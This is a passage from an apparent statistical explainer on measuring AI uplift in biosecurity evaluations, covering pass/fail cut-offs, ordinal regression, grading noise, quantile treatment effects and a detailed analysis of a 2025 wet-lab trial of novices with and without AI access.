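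A pass/fail test also doesn't do what OpenAI introduced it to do. Snapinn and Jiang explain that researchers often adopt a cut-off to show that an effect is large enough to matter. But the test still checks only whether the difference between the arms is zero, and with enough people even a trivial difference in success rates will be statistically significant. They recommend testing for an effect with the full scores and then judging its size separately. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Despite the title, their central test compares typical grades, not the share of people above a cut-off. The difference must be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, just above the experts' gain of 0.88.

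### When only full success matters

All these calculations assume that AI access shifts everyone's score by the same amount and that researchers want to measure that shift. In *Should responder analyses be conducted on continuous outcomes?*, Abugov, Clark and colleagues (2023) caution against cut-offs, but they define benefit as the difference between the means, which leaves a cut-off little chance of doing better. For some tasks that definition is wrong. A rise from 2 to 3 on OpenAI's scale adds as much to the mean as a rise from 9 to 10, but only the second produces an answer with every key step. Snapinn and Jiang accept this point for medicine. When a test value decides whether a patient has surgery, they say, the share of patients beyond that value is highly relevant, however much statistical power is lost.

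Using a cut-off can also reduce the number of people a trial needs. Under concentrated gain, the trial would need about 320 people per arm to detect the difference in means with 80% power, but only about 270 to detect the difference in pass rates at a cut-off of 80. The mean averages a large gain for one person in ten over everybody, while the pass rate counts the people whom that gain moves past the cut-off. A commenter on van Zwet's post gives a more extreme example, in which two groups have almost identical means but one group's scores are twice as spread out. Comparing the groups at a suitable cut-off takes 443 people per group, while comparing their means takes about 39 million. Van Zwet agreed that a treatment can change the proportions without changing the mean, and said that whether such a result is misleading is partly a matter of opinion. In an uplift trial, it would not be misleading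 if the proportion was the share of people who could complete the task.

Researchers who want to know about success can still record full scores. Another commenter compares recording only pass or fail to a track coach replacing her stopwatch with one that reads "fast" or "slow", because each runner either makes the team or does not. Researchers can keep the exceedance probability as their estimand and use every score to estimate it, for instance by fitting a normal curve and calculating the area above 80. In the invented control arm, this reduces the standard error from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.16. However, the estimate can be wrong if the scores do not follow the assumed curve, and it is least accurate when the gain is concentrated, which is the case a cut-off is good at detecting. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the AI arm under concentrated gain puts 1.4%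 of people above 80, when the true figure is 3.2%.

Scores below the cut-off are also worth examining because, as Marcus points out, nobody knows how a score in an experiment relates to success outside it, where a group could work together, take far longer and learn from its mistakes. OpenAI's participants worked alone in sessions of at most five hours. Someone who scored 7 under those conditions might have scored 10 given a month.

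### Reporting every cut-off

One way to avoid the choice is to report the exceedance probability at every possible cut-off. Each arm then has a curve that starts at 100% for the lowest score and falls towards zero, and the vertical gap between the curves is the risk difference at that cut-off. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026) calls the equivalent quantity the distributional effect and defines it as F₁(y) − F₀(y), where F₁ and F₀ are the shares scoring at or below y with and without treatment. Counting people below a score instead of above it only reverses the sign. In the invented trial, the curves pass through these points:

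| Cut-off | Control arm | Even gain | Concentrated gain | Odds ratio, even gain | Odds ratio, concentrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 23.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 80 | 0.135% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 | 24.5 |

A researcher who looked only at a cut-off of 60 would see almost no difference between an even gain and a concentrated gain. The full curves show that the even gain raises the pass rate more at 50, and the concentrated gain raises it far more at 70 and above.

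An ordinary 95% interval around each point is not enough, because with many cut-offs the chance that at least one interval misses the truth is well above 5%. A simultaneous band covers the whole true curve 95% of the time. Researchers usually construct it with the bootstrap, which imitates repeated trials by resampling the people in the actual one:

1. Draw 40 people from each arm at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference at every cut-off.
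2. At each cut-off, divide the distance between the new difference and the original one by the standard error. Keep the largest value.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and find k, the number that the largest value stays below in 95% of the repetitions.
4. Draw the band k standard errors above and below the original curve.

A band of this type is wider than a collection of separate intervals, as *Uniform inference for value functions* (2019) shows by plotting them together. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine cut-offs, and a Bonferroni correction would put k at about 2.8 instead of the usual 1.96. The bootstrap value is lower because neighbouring cut-offs classify most people in the same way. *Quantile and Distribution Treatment Effects on the Treated with Possibly Non-Continuous Outcomes* (2024) provides bands that remain valid when scores can take only a few values, as on such a scale. Comparing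 whole distributions can also reveal an effect that leaves the average unchanged, which *Estimation of distributional effects of treatment and control under selection on observables* (2019) presents as the main merit of its test.

Resampling cannot create a score higher than the highest one observed, so above that score the bootstrap band has zero width, as the usual interval for a proportion does after zero successes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between them, gives a band of constant width, so it avoids this problem. But with 40 people per arm, the band extends about 30 percentage points either side of the estimate, while the true difference at a score of 80 is at most about 3 points.

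### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression combines the evidence from all the cut-offs into one number. It uses only the order of the scores, so it suits grades and completed steps, where the distance from 3 to 4 may not equal the distance from 8 to 9. The most common version is the proportional-odds model. For every cut-off c,

log[P(Y ≥ c) / P(Y < c)] = α_c + β × A

where A is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm. Each cut-off has its own α_c, which reflects how hard it is to reach, but β is the same throughout. The proportional-odds assumption is that AI access multiplies the odds of reaching any cut-off, low or high, by the same factor, e^β. If that holds, people in the middle of the scale provide evidence about the top. Snapinn and Jiang note that the model typically has considerably more power than a pass/fail split of the same scale. Much of that benefit comes simply from having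 more than two categories; Altman and Royston observe that four or five groups can lose very little information.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues divided four laboratory tasks into successive steps and fitted a Bayesian ordinal model to how far each person got. Depending on the task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI access raised the odds of reaching a later step, although the test of final completion found no significant difference. They argue that pass/fail outcomes miss partial progress, a serious limitation when few people finish.

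Whether we can infer anything about completion from progress through the early steps depends on whether we assume even or concentrated gain. In the table above, the odds ratio under even gain rises slowly from 1.5 to 2.2, so one number describes it tolerably well. Under concentrated gain it rises from 1.2 to 24.5. Ordinal regression would estimate a single odds ratio of roughly 1.3 for concentrated gain, because most people score near the middle and have the most influence on the estimate. It would estimate about 1.5 for even gain, and so would rank concentrated gain as the smaller effect. Multiplying the control arm's odds at 80 by 1.3 predicts a success rate of about 0.18% with AI access, one-eighteenth of the true 3.2%.

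Analysts can check whether the odds ratio differs between cut-offs by calculating it separately at each one, or by fitting a model that lets β vary. With 40 people per arm, this check is weakest at the highest cut-offs, where it matters most. The control arm will usually have nobody above 80 and perhaps one person above 70, so an odds ratio of 24.5 there would be hard to tell from one of 2.

### Grading noise

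So far we have assumed that each score measures the work exactly. Real grades contain error, because graders misread, differ in strictness and vary from day to day. Random error is as likely to raise a grade as to lower it, so it makes the estimated difference in means less precise without biasing it, but it does bias the estimated exceedance probability.

Suppose true scores in the control arm have a standard deviation of 10 and grading adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. Variances add, so the grades have a standard deviation of √(100 + 25), or about 11.2. The cut-off of 80 is now 2.7 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3, and the share of people above it rises from 0.135% to about 0.37%. The share rises because far more people have true scores just below a high cut-off than above it. About 2.1% of the control population has a true score between 70 and 80,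 roughly 16 times the share above 80, so errors lift many more people over the cut-off than they push below it. Only about a quarter of the control participants with a grade above 80 have a true score above 80.

Grading error raises the measured pass rate in both arms, but by a larger factor in the arm without AI. Under concentrated gain, the AI arm's rate rises only from 3.2% to 3.6%. The risk difference barely changes, from 3.1 to 3.2 percentage points, but the risk ratio drops from 24 to about 10. Noisy grading therefore overstates how many people can succeed and understates the factor by which AI access raises the success rate.

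The same process flatters the best plan in a trial. A plan gets the highest grade partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be favourable. Given a grade of g in the control arm, the expected true score is

50 + [100/(100 + 25)] × (g − 50) = 50 + 0.8 × (g − 50)

The highest of 40 grades averages about 74, but the plan that receives it has an expected true score of about 69, so around five points of the winning grade are luck. A second grader who had not seen the first grade would give the same plan about 69 on average.

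Averaging independent gradings reduces the problem, because the standard deviation of the error is divided by the square root of the number of gradings. With two gradings per plan, the control share above 80 is about 0.23%, and with four it is 0.18%, not far from the true 0.135%. Four gradings also reduce the amount by which luck inflates the top grade from five points to a little over one. Researchers need to regrade all the plans, or choose which to regrade without regard to their scores. Rechecking only the apparent successes removes people who passed because of grading error but misses those who failed because of it.

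Gupta and colleagues had experts grade each plan four to six times without knowing whether its author had used AI. Two technical and two operational experts scored every plan, and another expert joined when two scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or 30 percentage points on a probability. OpenAI's procedure was less suited to averaging. One expert scored each answer, a second confirmed the score, and an automated grader checked it. A second expert who starts from the first one's score can catch blunders but doesn't provide an independent grade.

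Repetition also cannot remove an error that graders share. OpenAI found that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and more detailed, and suggested that the higher completeness scores might reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they had found out. Graders who reward length would all make this mistake, and more often in the AI arm. In one domain that Gupta and colleagues studied, the technical experts put the average chance of a plan leading to successful delivery of a weapon at 7%, and the operational experts put it at 25%. Adding more technical experts would only make the 7% estimate more precise. To test whether plans were reliable enough to be dangerous, Gupta and colleagues used the lower of the two panels' averages, which makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more likely.

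## The 2025 laboratory trial: nine successes among 153 novices

Researchers can avoid much of this grading noise by measuring a physical result with instruments. Active Site, a research nonprofit, did this in an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 that tested whether AI access helps novices with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports several analyses of the same 153 participants. The AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm, about the same or clearly better, depending on the estimand.

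None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Everyone could search the internet, and the AI arm could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no protocols, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

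Three of the five tasks were "core" tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (making a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself). Together they model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were accurate pipetting, as a warm-up, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Two couriers who knew each participant's arm collected and mixed the samples, so the staff assessing them could not tell which arm each came from.

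### The planned comparison

The pre-specified primary estimand was the difference between the arms in the probability of completing all three core tasks, an exceedance probability with a demanding cut-off. Hong and colleagues analysed everyone in the arm they were assigned to and counted anyone who left without finishing as a failure, including two people in the AI arm who left within 48 hours and never opened the AI tools. The estimand is therefore the effect of offering access to the tools.

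Pilot simulations had suggested success rates of 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power, and the trial would produce about 14 successes in the control arm and 31 in the AI arm. It produced five (6.6%) and four (5.2%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), and Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.76.

This is not evidence that AI access made people worse. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18, and Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13 for statistical significance. The interval for the risk difference, −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, is more informative. It excludes the 21.6-point difference that the plan assumed, but it is compatible with AI access having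 doubled the success rate.

Hong and colleagues describe the trial as underpowered. Using the observed control rate, they estimate that it had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% in the AI arm) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). These figures are close to the power of a test based on the normal distribution. Fisher's test would have only about 24% and 59% power. Because so few people succeeded, the team switched from the pre-registered normal-distribution test to Fisher's before learning who was in which arm.

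The low success rates surprised most experts too. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% in the control arm and 27% in the AI arm. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. The trial's interval for the difference between the arms excludes the 15-point gap between the overall median forecasts.

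### One task at a time

| Task | Control arm (76 people) | AI arm (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.19 |
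| RNA measurement | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.76 |

Success at each task after pipetting was a planned secondary outcome. The clearest difference between the arms was in cell culture. It was larger in the planned supporting per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 51 of 64 people in the AI arm succeeded (80%), compared with 40 of 64 in the control arm (63%). The p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025 in this analysis.

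The per-protocol figure estimates the effect among people who kept attending, and it assumes that AI access did not affect who stayed. Similar numbers were excluded from each arm (13 from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, including two in each who had succeeded at cell culture), but people may have left the two arms for different reasons. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each reflects a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither analysis achieves.

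Results on later tasks partly reflect earlier ones. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so 53 people in the AI arm qualified to try it, compared with 42 in the control arm. Among those who qualified, 26% succeeded in the AI arm and 21% in the control arm, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 among all participants. However, the comparison among qualifiers is no longer randomised, because the people whom AI access helped through cell culture may differ in ability from the others who qualified.

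The AI arm led on two of the three core tasks but not on the sequence, which requires the same person to succeed at all three. Five of the control arm's nine successful virus producers also completed cloning, compared with four of the AI arm's 14. Active Site explains the low completion rates by saying that the probability of completing the sequence is the product of the probabilities for the three tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% for the control arm and 2.0% for the AI arm, below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. The product would be right only if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, but the same people tended to succeed at more than one task.

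After the trial ended, but while they were still blinded, Hong and colleagues lowered the success cut-off for virus production to a fifth of the original yield. They had supplied only small volumes of material, and they set the new cut-off to match what their own staff achieved. Blinding prevented them from choosing a cut-off to favour one arm, but the change still altered the estimand for both this task and the primary outcome, which now refer to an easier standard. The new cut-off also fits poorly with the task's milestone, a separate measurement meant to capture partial progress, because 14 people in the AI arm succeeded but only 10 reached the milestone.

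### Time to completion

In cell culture, the AI arm was about six days faster than the control arm, with a 95% interval from one to 11 days. Hong and colleagues had planned this comparison as an exploratory analysis. The restricted mean time to success was 33.3 days in the AI arm and 39.3 in the control arm. This average counts anyone who had not succeeded by the end of the period, here about 53 days, as having taken the full period.

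The figure therefore combines two effects, more people succeeding and people succeeding sooner, and does not mean that each successful participant saved six days. It also depends on the assumption that people who dropped out would have gone on to succeed at the same rate as those who stayed. The gap between the medians is larger, with half the AI arm having succeeded after about 31 days and half the control arm after about 45. Participants often worked on several tasks at once, so Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency. For the whole core sequence, the difference in restricted mean time was only 0.1 days, because almost nobody in either arm finished.

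### Steps reached

To capture partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. (The figure in Active Site's own summary is 16 of 17 steps.) Like the results for the five tasks in OpenAI's study, these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. Even if AI access only encouraged more people to start, the AI arm could lead at every later step.

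The ordinal regression described earlier uses the furthest step each person reached, so it counts each person's progress only once. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI access improved progress, but the analysis was exploratory and not one of the pre-specified estimands. The cloning results do not fit its proportional-odds assumption well, because the AI arm led at every step except the last. The pre-registered milestones gave weaker support. The AI arm did better on three of the four, including 75% against 65% in cell culture, but none of the differences was significant.

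Step counts also depend on how researchers code each step. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI arm's transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the trial's data, 56 people in that arm were recorded as having requested the correct materials for cloning, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested several materials, only some of them correct. The notebooks showed that only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method in their last attempt that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%.

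The original coding made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle, but under the new coding, many of the failures are classed as incorrect choices, often made after bad advice from the AI models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. But their recoded figures cover only the AI arm, so they do not show how the arms would compare at this step under the new coding.

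### The pooled ratio and its upper limit

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. It gives each person a skill level and each task its own difficulty and AI effect. It also assumes that the five AI effects come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks. The model did better than three alternatives in cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts data left out of the fitting.

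The model produces two estimates:

- For the core sequence, a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35
- For a "typical" task, a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62

The typical task is a hypothetical further task of the same general kind, attempted by people similar to the participants. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI access would raise the success rate on it. The pooled upper limit of 2.62 happens to match the one for the primary outcome. The primary limit is for completing the whole core sequence and is based on nine successes, whereas the pooled limit is for a single task and depends on the model's assumptions about how tasks resemble each other.

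Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift on a task is probably modest and that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. Gains can multiply across a sequence of tasks, so this conclusion does not apply to whole sequences. If AI access made success at each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely, given success at the previous ones, completing the whole sequence would be 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely. With a ratio of 2.62 per task, it would be 18 times as likely. The model's limit for the core sequence is only 2.35 because it reflects participants' results on those three tasks, including cloning, where the AI arm did slightly worse. A sequence of other tasks could have a much higher ratio.

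Easy tasks also pull the typical ratio down. Because 78% of the control arm succeeded at pipetting, the ratio for that task could have reached only 1.29 even if everyone in the AI arm had succeeded. Doubling the odds of success would multiply pipetting success by just 1.13, but would multiply a success rate of 6.6% by almost 1.9. A limit averaged over easy and hard tasks can therefore be too low for the hardest ones, which matter most when assessing dangerous capabilities.

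The pooled limit also does not apply to the ablest participants. The model allows skill to vary from person to person, but not the effect of AI. Suppose AI access raised the chance of completing the sequence from 6.6% to 80% for one person in 20 and did nothing for everyone else. The overall success rate would rise to about 10%, a ratio of 1.6, well inside every interval above. Yet those few people would be 12 times as likely to succeed. Active Site appropriately describes the range from 0.69 to about 2.4 as an estimate for "the average novice".

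The trial provides little direct evidence about the most able participants. Hong and colleagues planned to test whether the effect of AI access varied with non-verbal reasoning, and only cell culture had enough successes for the test. Participants with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, but there was no sign that the effect of AI access depended on the score. However, the interval is wide, and the odds ratio for AI access could be anywhere from 0.39 to 2.27 times as large for someone who scored one standard deviation higher.

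### Righetti's lessons

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One is that such trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. He proposes running trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still informative. He adds that this works only if developers can reverse a release decision or tighten safeguards later, and if the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

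He also argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. His third lesson is that trials of expert teams working on novel problems will be much harder to design, so researchers should start piloting them now.

A fourth lesson is that a trial can understate or overstate the effect AI access would have outside it. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model diagnose a failed experiment. It is plausible but unproven that poor use of AI held participants back. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier AI use nor more image uploads predicted success in cell culture, though again the intervals were wide. Finally, Righetti urges developers to build safeguards before a trial shows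 they are needed, because safeguards take months to develop.

He considers the trial valuable partly because it established a baseline for novices, which experts had disagreed about. He says that if a future trial found an uplift of 15 percentage points, people could now interpret it better. A repeat trial of the same size, with the same control rate, would detect an effect that large about 80% of the time.

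Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% before the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to assume that a new trial had found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The forecasters thus treated completion of the core sequence as relevant to the risk, but expected a fivefold increase in completion to raise the risk by much less than fivefold.

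### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics argue that the trial studied the wrong population. Experts know what to ask an AI and can spot a wrong answer, so they are likely to benefit from a more capable model before novices do. By the time a novice trial shows a large effect, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers were not novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States.

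The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to commit mass murder, the United States would have about 300 such people in its general population and 0.2 among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. On those assumptions, novices would account for most successful attacks unless an expert was more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

Whether the difference could be that large depends on how often novices would succeed in reality, which the trial did not measure. About 6% of its participants completed the core sequence, but Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to complete the tasks as one continuous project. If a real novice's chance were one in 100,000, an expert with a 1.5% chance would be 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The reply also assumes that experts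 and novices are equally likely to want to attack, and it leaves out the greater damage an expert's attack might do. It is a good reason to keep studying novices, but an evaluator who wants early warning would still need to test experts.

Testing experts raises a statistical problem, because a recent PhD and a professor with 20 years of laboratory experience can differ far more than two novices do. One proposal is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order. Comparing each expert's two results removes much of the variation between people, provided the two tasks are equally hard and practice on the first does not help much with the second.

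## Quantile treatment effects

A pass/fail result shows how many people reach a given score. If a trial records each person's score, researchers don't need a success cut-off. They can instead choose a position in the ranking, such as the 90th percentile, and measure how much higher the score at that position is with AI access.

The measure goes back to work by the statisticians Kjell Doksum and Erich Lehmann in 1974. As before, F₁(y) and F₀(y) are the shares of people who score at or below y with and without AI access. The quantile at level q is the lowest score at which that share reaches q:

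Q₁(q) = min{y : F₁(y) ≥ q}, and Q₀(q) = min{y : F₀(y) ≥ q}

The quantile treatment effect is Q₁(q) − Q₀(q). *Quantile Treatment Effects and Bootstrap Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization* (Zhang and Zheng, 2018) describes it as the horizontal difference between the two distributions. The risk difference at a cut-off is the vertical difference between the same two distribution curves.

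In the invented trial, the 90th percentile is 62.8 in the control population. Under concentrated gain, AI access raises it to 68.8, an effect of 6.0 points. Under even gain, the effect is 2.5 points at every quantile.

The two scores usually belong to different people, so the effect at the 90th percentile is generally not the 90th percentile of individual gains. Athey and Imbens argue that the difference in quantiles may still be the more natural quantity for a policymaker who must choose one condition for everyone, since that choice should depend only on the two distributions of scores. Deciding whether to release an AI system is a similar choice.

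### Estimation

The simplest method sorts the scores in each arm and subtracts the control arm's quantile from the treatment arm's. With 40 people in an arm, the 90th percentile is the 36th score from the bottom, which is the fifth-highest.

Quantile regression reaches the same result by minimising a penalty. For the 90th percentile, each point a score lies above the fitted value adds 0.9 to the penalty, and each point it lies below adds 0.1. A small increase in the fitted value lowers the penalty for everyone above it and raises the penalty for everyone below. These changes cancel out when nine times as many people lie below as above. Zhang and Zheng note that when trial arm is the only predictor, the regression gives exactly the difference between the two sample quantiles.

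With 40 people, any value between the fifth-highest and fourth-highest scores can serve as the 90th percentile. Some software reports the lower score and some interpolates between the two. The gap between these scores averages about 1.4 points in the invented control arm and about 2.6 points in the AI arm under concentrated gain. Researchers should name the rule in advance, because the choice can matter as much as the mean gain of 2.5 points.

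### The standard error

The share of a 40-person control arm that scores at or below 62.8 varies around 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or 4.7 percentage points. Near 62.8, each extra point of score includes another 1.76% of the population, so an error of 4.7 percentage points in the share corresponds to an error of 4.7/1.76, or about 2.7 points, in the estimated 90th-percentile score.

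The 1.76% per point is the density of scores at the quantile, usually written f. In general, the large-sample variance of one arm's sample quantile is

q(1 − q)/(n f²)

and the variance of the quantile effect is the sum of this quantity for the two arms. The numerator gets smaller towards the top of the distribution, but f² falls faster because so few people score there. With normal scores, the standard error of the median is 1.25 times that of the mean. The figure is 1.7 for the 90th percentile, 2.1 for the 95th and 3.7 for the 99th.

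A concentrated gain makes the estimate less precise because it spreads out the top scores. Near the AI arm's 90th percentile, each one-point range of scores contains only 0.94% of people, which raises the standard error of that percentile to about 5.0 points. With a standard error of 2.7 points in the other arm, the standard error of the effect is √(2.7² + 5.0²), or about 5.7 points.

| Concentrated gain, 40 people per arm | Control arm | AI arm | Effect | Standard error | Effect divided by standard error |
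|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.0 | 52.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Median | 50.0 | 51.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 75th percentile | 56.7 | 59.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| 90th percentile | 62.8 | 68.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 95th percentile | 66.4 | 76.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 1.3 |

The effect at the 90th percentile is more than twice the mean gain, but a one-sided 5% test has similar power to detect either, about 28% for the 90th percentile and 26% for the mean. The large-sample formula gives higher power at the 95th percentile, but it is unreliable there because only two people in each arm score above that percentile.

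If the gain is concentrated, a two-sided test with 80% power needs about 285 people per arm for the 90th percentile, 320 for the mean and 270 for the pass rate at a cut-off of 80. If the gain is even, the test needs about 730 people per arm for the 90th percentile, 250 for the mean and 12,800 for the pass rate. A researcher who doesn't know which pattern to expect therefore risks a much smaller loss of power with the 90th percentile than with a very high cut-off.

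To show that the gain was concentrated at the top, researchers have to compare the effect at the 90th percentile with the effect at the median. A significant effect at the 90th percentile is not enough, because an even gain also raises that score. Under concentrated gain, the 90th-percentile effect exceeds the median effect by 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, and detecting the difference would take around 450 people per arm.

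### Four people above the line

In a 40-person arm, only four people score above the 90th percentile, and the estimate doesn't depend on how far above it they score. All four could gain another 30 points without changing the estimate. This protects it from a single extreme score, but it also leaves out further gains by the people who would matter most if a task needed exceptional performance.

Coarse scoring adds to the problem. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and five people in an arm score 8 or more. The 90th percentile is the fifth-highest score, so if one of the five had scored 7 instead, the estimate could drop by a whole point. That is more than the average gain of 0.88 among OpenAI's experts.

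*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* used five-question tests, so scores could differ only by multiples of 20 percentage points. Instead of quantile effects, Contractor and Reyes reported the share of students who reached each possible score. On the first test, AI access raised the share with at least 40% correct by 8.3 percentage points and the share with at least 60% correct by 10.6 points. With scores this coarse, changes of that size can leave most quantiles unchanged.

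The standard error is also hard to estimate, because the formula needs the density at the quantile. One way to estimate the density is to count the people within five points of the quantile. In the invented AI arm under concentrated gain, that count is about four, give or take two. A count of two would double the arm's estimated standard error, and a count of six would reduce it by a third.

The bootstrap avoids estimating the density, but it can only return scores that someone in the trial received. When analysts resample an arm of 40 people, the 90th percentile is one of five scores, the third-highest to the seventh-highest, about 80% of the time. The usual 95% bootstrap interval for one arm runs from the tenth-highest score to the second-highest. By binomial arithmetic, this interval contains the true 90th percentile only 91% of the time, and the true value lies above it 8% of the time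 instead of the intended 2.5%. For the 95th percentile, even the highest score in the arm is below the true value 13% of the time, so any bootstrap interval of this kind will be too low at least that often. Intervals that are too low understate top performance, which is the more harmful error when evaluating dangerous capabilities.

Athey and Imbens again used data from the job-training experiment as an example. They calculated bootstrap standard errors for the quantile effects and used the shuffling test to get exact p-values for the difference in quantiles.

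| Quantile of earnings | Estimated effect | Bootstrap standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $0 | $0 | 1.000 |
| 25th percentile | $490 | $350 | 0.003 |
| Median | $1,040 | $900 | 0.189 |
| 75th percentile | $2,340 | $910 | 0.029 |
| 90th percentile | $2,780 | $1,970 | 0.071 |

At the 25th percentile, the bootstrap standard error would give a p-value of about 0.16, more than 50 times the exact p-value, mainly because about 30% of people earned nothing, which makes the estimates at the lower quantiles far from normally distributed. Uplift trials on very hard tasks can also have many scores of zero. The shuffling test keeps its stated false-positive rate whatever the distribution of scores, but it tests only whether AI access affected anyone and gives no interval for the size of the effect.

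Averaging the effect over a range of quantiles smooths out some of the jumps. *Rectified Linear Unit Regression* (2026) does this for the effect of a lottery offer on how often people made outpatient visits. The effect tended to be larger at higher quantiles, but the confidence interval was widest for the top tenth, where the data were sparsest. In an uplift trial, averaging over the top tenth gives the difference between the mean scores of the best 10% in each arm. Under concentrated gain, that difference is about 10 points.

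### Exact limits for one arm

Researchers can calculate confidence limits for a single arm's quantile without estimating a density, bootstrapping or assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. Each person independently has a 10% chance of scoring above the true 90th percentile. In an arm of n people, the probability that everyone scores below it is 0.9ⁿ. The highest score is a valid 95% upper limit if this probability is no more than 0.05, which requires at least 29 people. With fewer, the data provide no finite upper limit at that confidence level, unless the test has a maximum score.

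| Quantile | People needed for a one-sided 95% upper limit | People needed for the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 29 | 36 |
| 95th percentile | 59 | 72 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 368 |

An arm needs 299 people for a 95% chance that its best score exceeds the true 99th percentile. The same calculation gives the number of consecutive failures needed to exclude a 1% success rate with 95% confidence. OpenAI's study had 25 experts per arm, so the best score in an arm has only a 93% chance of exceeding the true 90th percentile. If the outcome of the 153-person laboratory trial had been a score, each arm would have been large enough for the 95th percentile but far too small for the 99th.

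The ranked scores in each arm give a confidence interval for its 90th percentile. With 40 people in an arm, the number who score above the true 90th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of four. This number has a 97% probability of being between one and eight, so the range from the ninth-highest score to the highest is a 97% confidence interval. In the invented trial, this interval runs on average from about 58 to 72 in the control arm and, under concentrated gain, from about 61 to 85 in the AI arm.

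Subtracting opposite ends of the two arms' intervals gives an interval for the effect of about −11 to 27 points. Its confidence level is at least 94%, because both arms' intervals contain their true values 0.97 × 0.97 of the time. The large-sample formula gives a narrower interval, −5 to 17, but it relies on an approximation that is hardly justified with four people per arm.

### Extreme quantiles

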